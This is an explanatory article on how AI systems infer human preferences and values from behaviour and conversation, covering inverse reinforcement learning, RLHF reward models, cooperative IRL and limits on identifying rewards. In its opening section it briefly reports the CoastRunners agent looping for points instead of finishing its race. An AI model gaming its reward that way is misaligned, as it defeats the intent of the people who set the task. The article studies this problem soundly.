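# Learning Human Values from Behaviour and Conversation Instead of Brain Data

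## What is being inferred, and from what kinds of data?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence about that person. Economists made the problem more precise in the 1930s, when some of them proposed defining what people want by what they choose. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face the same problem, because an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, whether it picks a route, ranks the posts in a feed or answers a question, needs some account of what would count as doing it well.

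Researchers try to learn goals from people because, for many tasks, a goal written down by a programmer leads to the wrong behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent kept driving in loops, which earned a high score, and never finished the race. For other tasks, nobody knows how to write the goal down. *The Nature of Preferences* (Lambert) compares two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers will like one poem better, but unlike the question of who is president, the request has no correct answer.

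### Preferences, values and reward functions

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, such as tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, unlike a judgement such as "good", which applies to one thing at a time. Preferences are also subjective, in that they always belong to someone.

A *value* is a standard that a person uses to judge outcomes and would endorse on reflection, such as honesty or health. A single choice may conflict with a person's values, since people who value honesty still lie occasionally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that values are more basic than preferences, and that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

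A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. Researchers use it to represent what a person wants, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to find its way around a rug. Its reward function consists of three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting dirty and one for reaching the goal. These weights contain more information than a ranking, because they also determine how much dirt is worth tolerating to stay off the rug. A reward function can also be more definite than the person's own preferences. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but a reward function has to give both a number,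 and so it ranks one above the other or treats them as equal.

All three differ in an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015): someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. In the evening, with the packet on the table, she ranks a cigarette above no cigarette and lights up. When her doctor asks, she ranks a life without cigarettes above a life with them. That second ranking reflects a value, perhaps her health or not being ruled by a habit. A reward function fitted only to her evenings would assign cigarettes a high reward and correctly predict that she will smoke tomorrow, but a system that used it to do her shopping might order another carton. Evans and colleagues make the general point that a model can predict a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

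Many people are in this position. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About two thirds of smokers (67.7%) wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Sales records alone would show most of these people still buying cigarettes.

Economists call a ranking inferred from what someone chose, here the smoker's evening cigarette, a *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words or ratings, here what she tells the doctor. People disagree about which should count when the two conflict. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have much authority, partly because people choose things that harm them, for reasons such as ignorance or addiction.

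Usage is looser in the technical literature. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that definitions of the task were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. "Value" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert notes that authors use the word in both senses and don't always specify which they mean.

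### Behaviour, conversation and neural data

*Behaviour* covers choices, demonstrations, clicks and whatever else people do that bears on what they want. In a very large example, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers took trips that users had made with navigation switched on and looked for the reward function that best explained them. The researchers assumed that the routes people drove already reflected trade-offs such as how much they disliked hills or how many extra minutes a pretty road was worth to them, so they didn't have to ask. With the learned rewards, the system's route matched the driver's exactly on about 50% of car trips worldwide, compared with 43% for the better of two hand-designed rules.

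This method is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a system learns by trial and error how to collect a lot of reward. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. The control theorist Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set it out for AI.

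Much of the relevant behaviour is less deliberate than a car trip. If someone lunges for a robot's off switch, the robot's designers can treat that as evidence that the robot was about to do something with a very low reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what people value, since somebody must have taken the trouble to line them up.

*Conversation* covers answers, explanations and corrections. Suppose a travel assistant asks whether its user wants a window or an aisle seat. She answers, "Aisle, my knee is bad," and later corrects the assistant by saying, "No, not a night flight." Her answer settles the choice of seat, and her explanation is also relevant to many other choices, such as whether to book a hotel with four flights of stairs. People can also express preferences about outcomes that nobody gets to choose between. For example,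 most people could say which lottery prize they would rather win.

Ratings and comparisons lie between behaviour and conversation. They matter a great deal in practice because *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, relies on them. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Engineers collect many such judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The rater's judgement resembles behaviour because she picks one option over another. But she picks because someone asked her to, the result may never affect her, and she gives no reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a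 person's answers are just one more thing she does or reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

*Neural data* are recordings of brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person lies in a scanner. Surgically implanted electrodes record from nearby neurons. EEG can detect the error-related potential, a brain response that follows the perception of a mistake. Someone who watches a robot arm reach for the wrong cup may produce this response without speaking or moving. Some researchers have proposed using brain signals like this as additional evidence about what people want.

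### From data to a reward function

A car trip, a sentence and a voltage on the scalp look like very different things to learn from. The reasoning that leads from each of them to a reward function is nevertheless the same, and it rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Write *r* for a candidate reward function and *d* for the data. Then

$$P(r \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(d \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

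The left side is the probability that *r* represents what the person wants, given the data. *P(r)* is the *prior*, the probability of *r* before the data came in. *P(d | r)* is a model of the person, which gives the probability that someone with that reward function would act, speak or respond in this way. The denominator adds up the same product over all the candidates, so that the final probabilities sum to one. A candidate ends up more probable if it was plausible to begin with and if people who want what it describes would tend to produce such data.

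The conclusion a system can draw from observing the smoker light up depends almost entirely on its assumptions about how people behave. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that she wants a life with cigarettes and that she wants a life without them, each with a prior probability of 50%. The figures here are invented, but the point does not depend on them. The system observes her light a cigarette after dinner. If its designers assumed that people mostly do what they want, they might expect a contented smoker to light up on 90% of evenings and a would-be quitter on 10%. The cigarette would then raise the probability that she wants to smoke from 50% to 90%. If they instead allowed for addiction and put the would-be quitter at 80%, the same cigarette would raise it only to about 53%.

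Words go into the formula in the same way. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit has a 90% chance of telling her doctor so, and a contented smoker has a 20% chance of saying the same thing to avoid a lecture. Starting from the second set of assumptions, her statement raises the probability that she wants to quit to 80%. Instructions need one more step, because a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues link each sentence to the set of robot paths that fit it, and then treat the speaker as having chosen this sentence over the others because she likes those paths better.

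With neural data, *P(d | r)* has to describe how the brain of a person with a given reward function would respond. To work that out, researchers need other evidence, typically recordings made when they already knew the person's preferences from her choices or answers. So brain recordings, like behaviour such as smoking a cigarette, have to be interpreted before researchers can infer a person's values from them.

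Researchers usually assume that people choose well, with some random error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) still describes IRL as assuming the human is approximately optimal, and calls this a big limitation when the person is learning how to get what she wants.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Sources of data can be compared by how much information they provide, which is usually measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a navigation app has to infer whether a driver likes scenery, whether she minds hills and whether she avoids motorways. There are eight possible combinations of answers. If all eight are equally likely, there are three bits of uncertainty, and a truthful answer to each question would remove them. A trip that revealed only whether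 she minds hills would leave four combinations, or two bits.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, there is less to find out. The general formula for uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of possibility *i*. Take an assistant that has only one fact about its user, that she smokes. If its designers go by the survey figures of VanFrank and colleagues, it should put the probability that she wants to quit at about 68%. The formula then gives 0.91 bits. In other words, the survey has removed less than a tenth of a bit from what would otherwise be an even guess, and a truthful answer to "Do you want to quit?" would remove the rest.

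Bits measure how sure a system has become, though, and a system can become sure of something false. In the first version of the smoker example, where the designers made no allowance for addiction, her cigarette cut the uncertainty from one bit to 0.47. If she is in fact one of the two thirds who want to quit, the system moved about half a bit closer to certainty about the wrong answer. A comparison between sources therefore has to cover how quickly each one reduces uncertainty, how much data that takes, and what no amount of data from it would settle.

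Data on behaviour and conversation are cheap to collect and already plentiful, while neural data require special equipment and sometimes surgery. Neural data are therefore worth collecting only if they would supply something the other two cannot, or supply it much faster. The question is whether behaviour and conversation can serve the purposes for which researchers have proposed using brain data.

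## How does a system infer preferences from what people do?

Bayes' rule requires a model of the person, and the first methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumed that people always choose the best available option. Later methods allow for mistakes, usually with the same formula that engineers use to train chatbots.

### Finding a reward function that fits

IRL describes a task in terms of *states*, the situations a person can be in, and *actions*, which move them from one state to another. For a driver, each stretch of road is a state and each turn at the end of it is an action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a known policy and works out all the reward functions for which that policy would be optimal.

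Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition that such a reward function has to meet. For every state *s* and every action *a*,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here *a\** is the action that the policy picks in state *s*, and *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s′*. *V(s′)* is the total reward the person can expect from *s′* onwards if she keeps to her policy, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. So if an optimal driver turns left at a junction, the road on the left, together with everything it leads to, must be worth at least as much to her as the road on the right. Since *V* depends on the reward function, her choice at each junction can rule out some reward functions.

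Too many reward functions still satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero on every road does, because it makes every route equally good, and so do many less trivial ones. A method therefore needs a second criterion for choosing among them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, lists Ng and Russell's approach among the maximum-margin methods, which look for a reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.

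Ng and Russell derived three algorithms. The first two require the entire policy, which for a driver means what she would do on every road, including roads she has never used. The third works from a limited set of observed trips, which is all a real system would have.

A city has thousands of roads, and learning a separate reward for each would take a huge number of trips. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem smaller by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a road, these might be minutes, metres of climbing and sea views. The system then has three weights to learn, and it can apply them to roads the driver has never seen. Their approach also suggests a way around the problem that many reward functions can explain the same choices. If a system finds routes with the same average minutes, climbing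 and views as the driver's, those routes earn the same average reward as hers whatever her weights are, so the system can do as well as she does without knowing them. That's enough to imitate her on similar trips, but not to work out what she'd want if the available roads were very different.

### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose the best option. A driver who loves scenery may miss her turning and end up on the motorway. If a system assumes that she always chooses optimally, it must conclude from that one trip that the motorway suits her at least as well as the scenic road. If she takes the scenic road the next day, the system can keep only the reward functions that give both routes the same value.

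Most researchers deal with this by assuming that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward:

$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(a'))}$$

The numerator is larger for options with a higher reward. The denominator adds up the same quantity over all the options, so the probabilities sum to one. The number *β* represents how reliably the person picks what is better for her. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and her choices carry no information about what she wants. As *β* grows, she picks the best option more often, and in the limit the formula reduces to the strict inequalities of the early methods.

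Jeon and colleagues give this justification for the formula. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short, on average, of the best available reward. Using the Boltzmann formula then adds the fewest assumptions about her, in the sense that it leaves the most uncertainty about what she will choose. The further her choices fall short, the lower *β* is.

Suppose a driver takes a scenic road instead of the motorway. The system has two hypotheses, that she loves scenery and that she loves speed, and it starts by giving each a probability of 50%. If she loves scenery, the scenic road has a reward of 1 and the motorway 0. If she loves speed, the rewards are the other way round. With *β* = 1, the probability that a scenery lover takes the scenic road is

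$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.73$$

and the probability that a speed lover takes it is about 0.27. Because the hypotheses started out equal, Bayes' rule gives "loves scenery" a probability of 0.73 after one trip. Every further scenic trip multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. After three trips, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the probability is 0.95. The uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.84 after the first trip and to 0.28 after the third.

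Now suppose that the designers had set *β* to 0.2. Each scenic trip then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, and three trips raise the probability to just 0.65. The system would need fifteen trips to reach 0.95. The driver does the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is how reliable the designers took her choices to be. More generally, after *n* scenic trips and *m* motorway trips,

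$$P(\text{loves scenery}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(n - m))}$$

so each motorway trip cancels out one scenic trip, whatever the reason for it.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, carries out this calculation over a range of reward functions and keeps a probability for each. This records how unsure the system still is, but it takes a lot of computation. The formula's denominator has to cover every route the driver could have taken, for every candidate reward function, and Jeon and colleagues note that the exact answer is often infeasible to compute. Much of the later work approximates the calculation or looks only for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable.

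*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, takes the second approach. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes would reproduce a driver's average minutes, climbing and views. The method picks the assignment with the most uncertainty, so that it assumes no habits without evidence. When each turning leads to one known road, a route's probability again grows exponentially with its reward. To find the weights, the system starts with a guess and works out how often a driver with those weights would use each road. It compares these figures with the roads the real driver used. If she drove along the coast more often than predicted, it raises the weight on sea views. It repeats this until the two sets of figures match as closely as they can.

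### Ratings of chatbot answers

The reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) use the same formula to predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(A))}{\exp(\beta\, r(A)) + \exp(\beta\, r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

where *A ≻ B* means that the person prefers A. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. Engineers usually leave *β* out, which amounts to setting it to 1, because the reward model can stretch or shrink its own scores instead.

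If the reward model scores one answer a unit above another, it predicts that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, just as with the scenic road. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if she picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if she picks the other. After a disagreement, training pushes the two scores towards each other, and past each other if enough raters disagree with the model.

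RLHF is therefore mathematically close to IRL, although the two fields have had little contact. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF hardly mention IRL, which he attributes mainly to how engineers arrived at a stable method. One practical difference is that a rater sees both of her options on the screen, whereas the system's designers have to guess which other routes the driver considered. If she has never heard of the coast road, they can't tell from her not taking it whether she likes the sea.

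### Corrections and off switches as choices

Jeon and colleagues used the Boltzmann formula to bring many kinds of behaviour into one framework, which they call *reward-rational choice*. To interpret something a person did, a designer has to specify the options that person was choosing from, whether or not anyone listed them, and map each option to behaviour by the machine. The mapping is needed because the reward function assigns numbers to paths and outcomes, not to a shove or the press of a button. The formula then applies as before.

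For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown the robot, and each option stands for itself. For a correction, such as pushing a robot arm away from a vase, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, in any direction and of any size. Each push stands for the robot's original path, smoothly bent to pass through the point the arm is pushed to.

A person with an off switch can press it or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for a path on which the robot stops and stays put, and leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. A press therefore means that the person preferred the first path to the second, which is the same form of comparison as a rater's choice between two chatbot answers.

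Praise and blame also need some interpretation. Jeon and colleagues treat blame as a preference for the path the person expected over the one she saw, instead of scoring "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1. They cite experiments in which people praised or blamed a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations.

Once these behaviours all have the same form, a system can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each is independent of the others given the reward function. Suppose the driver takes the scenic road one day and overrides her navigation app another day when it directs her to the motorway. If both choices have the same one-unit difference in reward and *β* is 1, they provide the same evidence as two scenic trips, and the probability that she loves scenery rises to 0.88.

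A system can also use the framework to choose which kind of evidence to ask for next, by calculating how much each kind is expected to reduce its uncertainty. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the system knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Their example of the robot and the rug helps explain why. A comparison of two paths that both end at the goal can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could also have shown the robot a path that didn't reach the goal.

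These inferences depend on the designers specifying the person's options correctly. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this is risky when nobody observes those options, since a wrong guess about them can make the inference worse. For example, someone who has not noticed the robot heading for the vase was not choosing to leave the off switch alone, but a system that assumes she was will treat her inaction as approval.

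### People who know that the machine is learning

People often know that a system is learning from them and may act differently as a result, which the discussion so far has left out. Someone who has noticed that a video site recommends more of whatever she watches may skip a clip she would enjoy because she doesn't want fifty more like it. A system that assumes she doesn't know her viewing affects its recommendations will wrongly infer that she wouldn't enjoy the clip.

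*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models preference learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to help it. The paper proves that the human's best policy in this game is not always the one that would be best if she were acting alone.

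For example, suppose the driver loves scenery but is running late, so the motorway is worth half a unit more to her today than the scenic road. If nobody is learning from the trip, she should take the motorway. But suppose she knows that her navigation app will use today's trip to choose her next ten routes, and that it can't tell she is late. Each of those ten trips would leave her one unit worse off if the app chose the motorway. Taking the scenic road today loses her half a unit but could save her up to ten, so she should take it, even though it's the worse road for her today.

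The app's designers then have to decide how it should interpret her trip. If the app treats the trip as ordinary behaviour and later finds out that she was late, it may wrongly conclude that she prefers the scenic road even when she is in a hurry. If the app assumes that she is teaching it, the trip is good evidence about the next ten days and poor evidence about how she drives when late. The app can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a person is teaching it when she isn't thinking about it at all. The advantages of cooperation therefore depend on each side roughly understanding what the other is doing.

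### Learning value systems from routes

A single reward function for each driver doesn't show how much of her behaviour comes from caring about the environment, say, and how much from wanting to arrive early. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these motives. They call the relative weights a person puts on her values her *value system*, and tested whether a computer could recover it from the routes she takes.

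Their example compares two routes. The city-centre route is short but wastes fuel in traffic, so it scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city centre totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She should take the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which matters more to her. An observer who saw her do so and assumed that people simply follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

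The method has two stages. In the first, the system learns to score how well a trip serves each value, such as sustainability. It does this by using the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to pairs of trips, where each pair has a number for how much better one trip serves the value than the other. In the second stage, the system uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer from a person's routes how much weight she gives each value.

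The researchers used comparisons in the first stage because if someone always picks option *a* over *b* and *c*, her choices never show which of *b* and *c* she likes better. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that groups people with similar value systems, relies on comparisons throughout for the same reason.

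The route study used simulated drivers on a network of 714 road segments adapted from part of Shanghai's road map. Each driver always took the best route according to a fixed set of weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the researchers used ten such sets. For the first stage, they generated 7,000 comparisons for each value. The learned meanings of the values were almost perfect and, combined with the true weights, ranked every test pair of trips correctly.

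In the second stage, the system reproduced the simulated drivers' choices exactly. It also predicted which of two random trips a driver would prefer with between 95% and 99.8% accuracy. But it didn't always recover the weights behind a driver's choices. One driver put a weight of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the system estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Trips on faster roads in the simulation also tended to use less fuel, so a driver who cared only about time and comfort took the same routes as one who also cared about the environment.

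This problem did not arise in a second simulation, of firefighters who had to weigh professional caution against saving as many people as possible. The system recovered the weights almost exactly, and its predictions were more than 99% accurate.

These conditions were favourable, however. The simulated agents made decisions by adding up weighted values, as the learning system assumed. In the second stage, the researchers also calculated directly from each agent's policy how often it would take each action, whereas a real system would have to estimate this from a limited number of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real-world data. The follow-up also used simulated environments.

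The group has tested a related method on real people, though with stated choices instead of observed trips. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers were each given nine pairs of train journeys and said which one in each pair they would take. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers decided in advance what would count as saving time, saving money and comfort, but they did not specify which journey was more comfortable when one had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains.

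A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of the choices, and separate weights for three groups matched 84.5%. The largest group, of about 262 people, put nearly all the weight on comfort, while about 88 people mostly cared about time and about 38 mostly cared about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The system did not use journey purpose to form the groups, so these patterns are some evidence that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. The heavy weight on comfort is harder to interpret, because the researchers left about 28% of cases open and suggest that the system may have defined comfort in those cases in whatever way best fitted the choices.

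They also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the same choices, without requiring it to use the three values. It matched 96.4% of them, about 16 percentage points more than the single set of weights. A more flexible model will nearly always fit better, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. But the researchers conclude that these travellers' preferences were too complex to be fully explained by a weighted sum of a few easily understood values. The simulated drivers, in contrast, had been designed to follow such a sum.

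## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a person wants?

Suppose a driver takes the scenic road to work every day because she wrongly thinks it is faster. The motorway would save her ten minutes, but she has never checked. Her trips look exactly like those of a driver who loves scenery. In the earlier example, three scenic trips raised the probability of "loves scenery" to 0.95, but only because the system assumed that every driver knows how long each road takes.

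Now suppose the system has a third hypothesis. It starts with a 45% probability that she loves scenery, 45% that she loves speed and knows which road is faster, and 10% that she loves speed but mistakenly thinks the scenic road is faster. Each scenic trip makes the second hypothesis less likely. But the first and third predict every trip equally well, so the odds between them stay at 4.5 to 1. The probability that she loves scenery can approach but never exceed about 82%, and even after a thousand scenic trips about 0.68 bits of uncertainty remain. This matters for a navigation app, because a driver who loves speed would be grateful to hear about the motorway, while a driver who loves scenery would ignore the suggestion.

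Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. The driver's reward function is not identifiable from her trips, because the trips also depend on her beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. In a town with ten junctions and two turnings at each, ten numbers fully describe her behaviour, one for the probability of turning left at each junction. By their count, it takes 211 numbers to describe her rewards, her patience and her beliefs about where each turning leads.

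Economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. This assumption rules out the mistaken driver, even though a real driver may be mistaken. Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted to win the game they were serving in. By also restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves what the players believed about their chances. When neither rewards nor beliefs are known in advance, behaviour leaves both partly uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the wider problem of an observer who is unsure of an agent's whole model of the world.

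A false belief about travel times is easy to test for. If someone tells the driver about the motorway and she switches to it, the system has good evidence that she cares about speed. But no test of this kind removes a more general ambiguity.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is the process that turns what she wants into what she does, including her skill, her false beliefs, her forgetfulness and her addictions. Feeding the reward function into the planner produces her policy *π*:

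$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the observer already knows *π* perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing. The observer has to work backwards from *π* to *p* and *R*.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

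The smoker who lights up every evening shows how much depends on the planner. Each of these pairs predicts her evenings perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Smoking is good | Order more cigarettes |
| Picks the worst option | Smoking is bad | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| Smokes whatever the rewards are | Everything is worth zero | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
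| Gives in to addiction | Smoking is bad | Help her quit |

The second row is an example of a general trick. Starting from any pair that fits the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that acts against the rewards. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same.

Opposite reward functions can explain the same behaviour even if the person plans sensibly. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which heavily favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the two cards. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

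A system can't avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose it has to decide how many cigarettes to buy for the smoker, and it can't tell whether each one is good for her or bad by the same amount. The worst mistakes are buying a full carton if she hates smoking and buying none if she loves it. Buying half a carton is half as bad as the worst mistake in either case, and any other amount does worse in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

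### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them. They argue that choosing the simplest pair would not lead to the right one.

The first step is to show that some silly pairs are about as short as any pair can be. Running the planner on the reward function in any pair that fits generates the person's policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The pair whose planner ignores rewards comes very close to this minimum, because it consists of the policy's program and a reward of zero. A few extra lines of code give another silly pair, in which the person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and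 0 for anything else. This step assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right pair is a single character.

The second step is that the sensible pair, which people would recognise as her real wants and real mistakes, is longer than this. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and give mostly informal reasons for it. Human errors are complicated. For example, how much people will pay for goods depends on the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to account for all of this. They also note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes without finding one.

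These reasons don't show that the sensible pair is longer than the shortest program for her behaviour. The pair may well be very long, but that program must be very long too. Perhaps the shortest way to generate everything she does is to run something like her real planner on her real reward function. The silly pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer than the sensible pair. The long search doesn't prove much either, since physicists also took centuries to find the laws of nature, and few people conclude from this that simplicity misled them.

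Armstrong and Mindermann's best reason is that the sensible pair contains information that her behaviour doesn't: which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. But this makes the pair longer than the shortest program only if that program doesn't already separate her wants from her errors, and nobody knows whether it does. It would be a little surprising if an evolved brain separated them so neatly, but this is a guess about brains and hasn't been proved.

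The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, its opposite is about as short, because a planner that minimises a number takes no more code than one that maximises it. Simplicity therefore gives a system almost no reason to conclude that someone loves cigarettes rather than hates them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider two possible fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards is fast as well as short. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the silly pairs described so far. But a new pair could combine two of these, using one in some situations and the other in the rest, with the split adjusted until its planner and reward function were equally complicated.

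### Ambiguity when the planner is known

An older ambiguity remains even when a system's designers know exactly how a person plans. Assuming that the driver is Boltzmann-rational rules out one case, the reward of zero on every road, since a driver who got nothing from any route would choose at random. *Reward shaping* is harder to exclude. Give every place *s* an arbitrary number *h(s)*, and define a new reward function

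$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where *γ* is the factor by which rewards count for less one step later. Under *r′*, the driver collects *h* when she arrives somewhere and pays it back when she leaves.

Suppose *h* is 5 for the coast and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The new reward function adds 5 for the turning that leads to the coast and subtracts 5 when she drives on. The total for each route to work is unchanged, so she makes the same choices under both functions, and we can't tell from her trips which one is hers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour in a fixed environment determines rewards only up to shaping of this kind, however rich the data.

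Shaping does no harm as long as the roads stay the same. But if roadworks divert the coastal turning through an industrial estate, the learned reward function still adds 5 for taking the turning and never subtracts it, because she no longer passes the coast. A system that relied on this function might send her through the estate every morning. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions can predict identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

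One remedy is to watch how she drives during the roadworks. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant, provided the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. They also report that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour, so a system does not always need to find the true one. Extra environments do not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward function behaves just like the original pair in all of them.

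Some ambiguities need no remedy. Adding 10 to the reward of every route, or doubling all the rewards, leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, so an app would recommend the same ones to a driver travelling alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what each kind of data leaves undetermined about rewards with what a given task requires. Doubling the driver's rewards would matter if the app chose a route for her and a passenger by adding up their rewards, because her wishes would then count twice as much as the passenger's.

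Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and plan for it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from the *feasible set*, which is all the reward functions that the data leave equally plausible. They propose choosing the option with the best worst-case result across that set. This is useful when the functions mostly agree about what to do. It is less useful when the set includes both loving cigarettes and hating them, because the result is again a compromise of half a carton.

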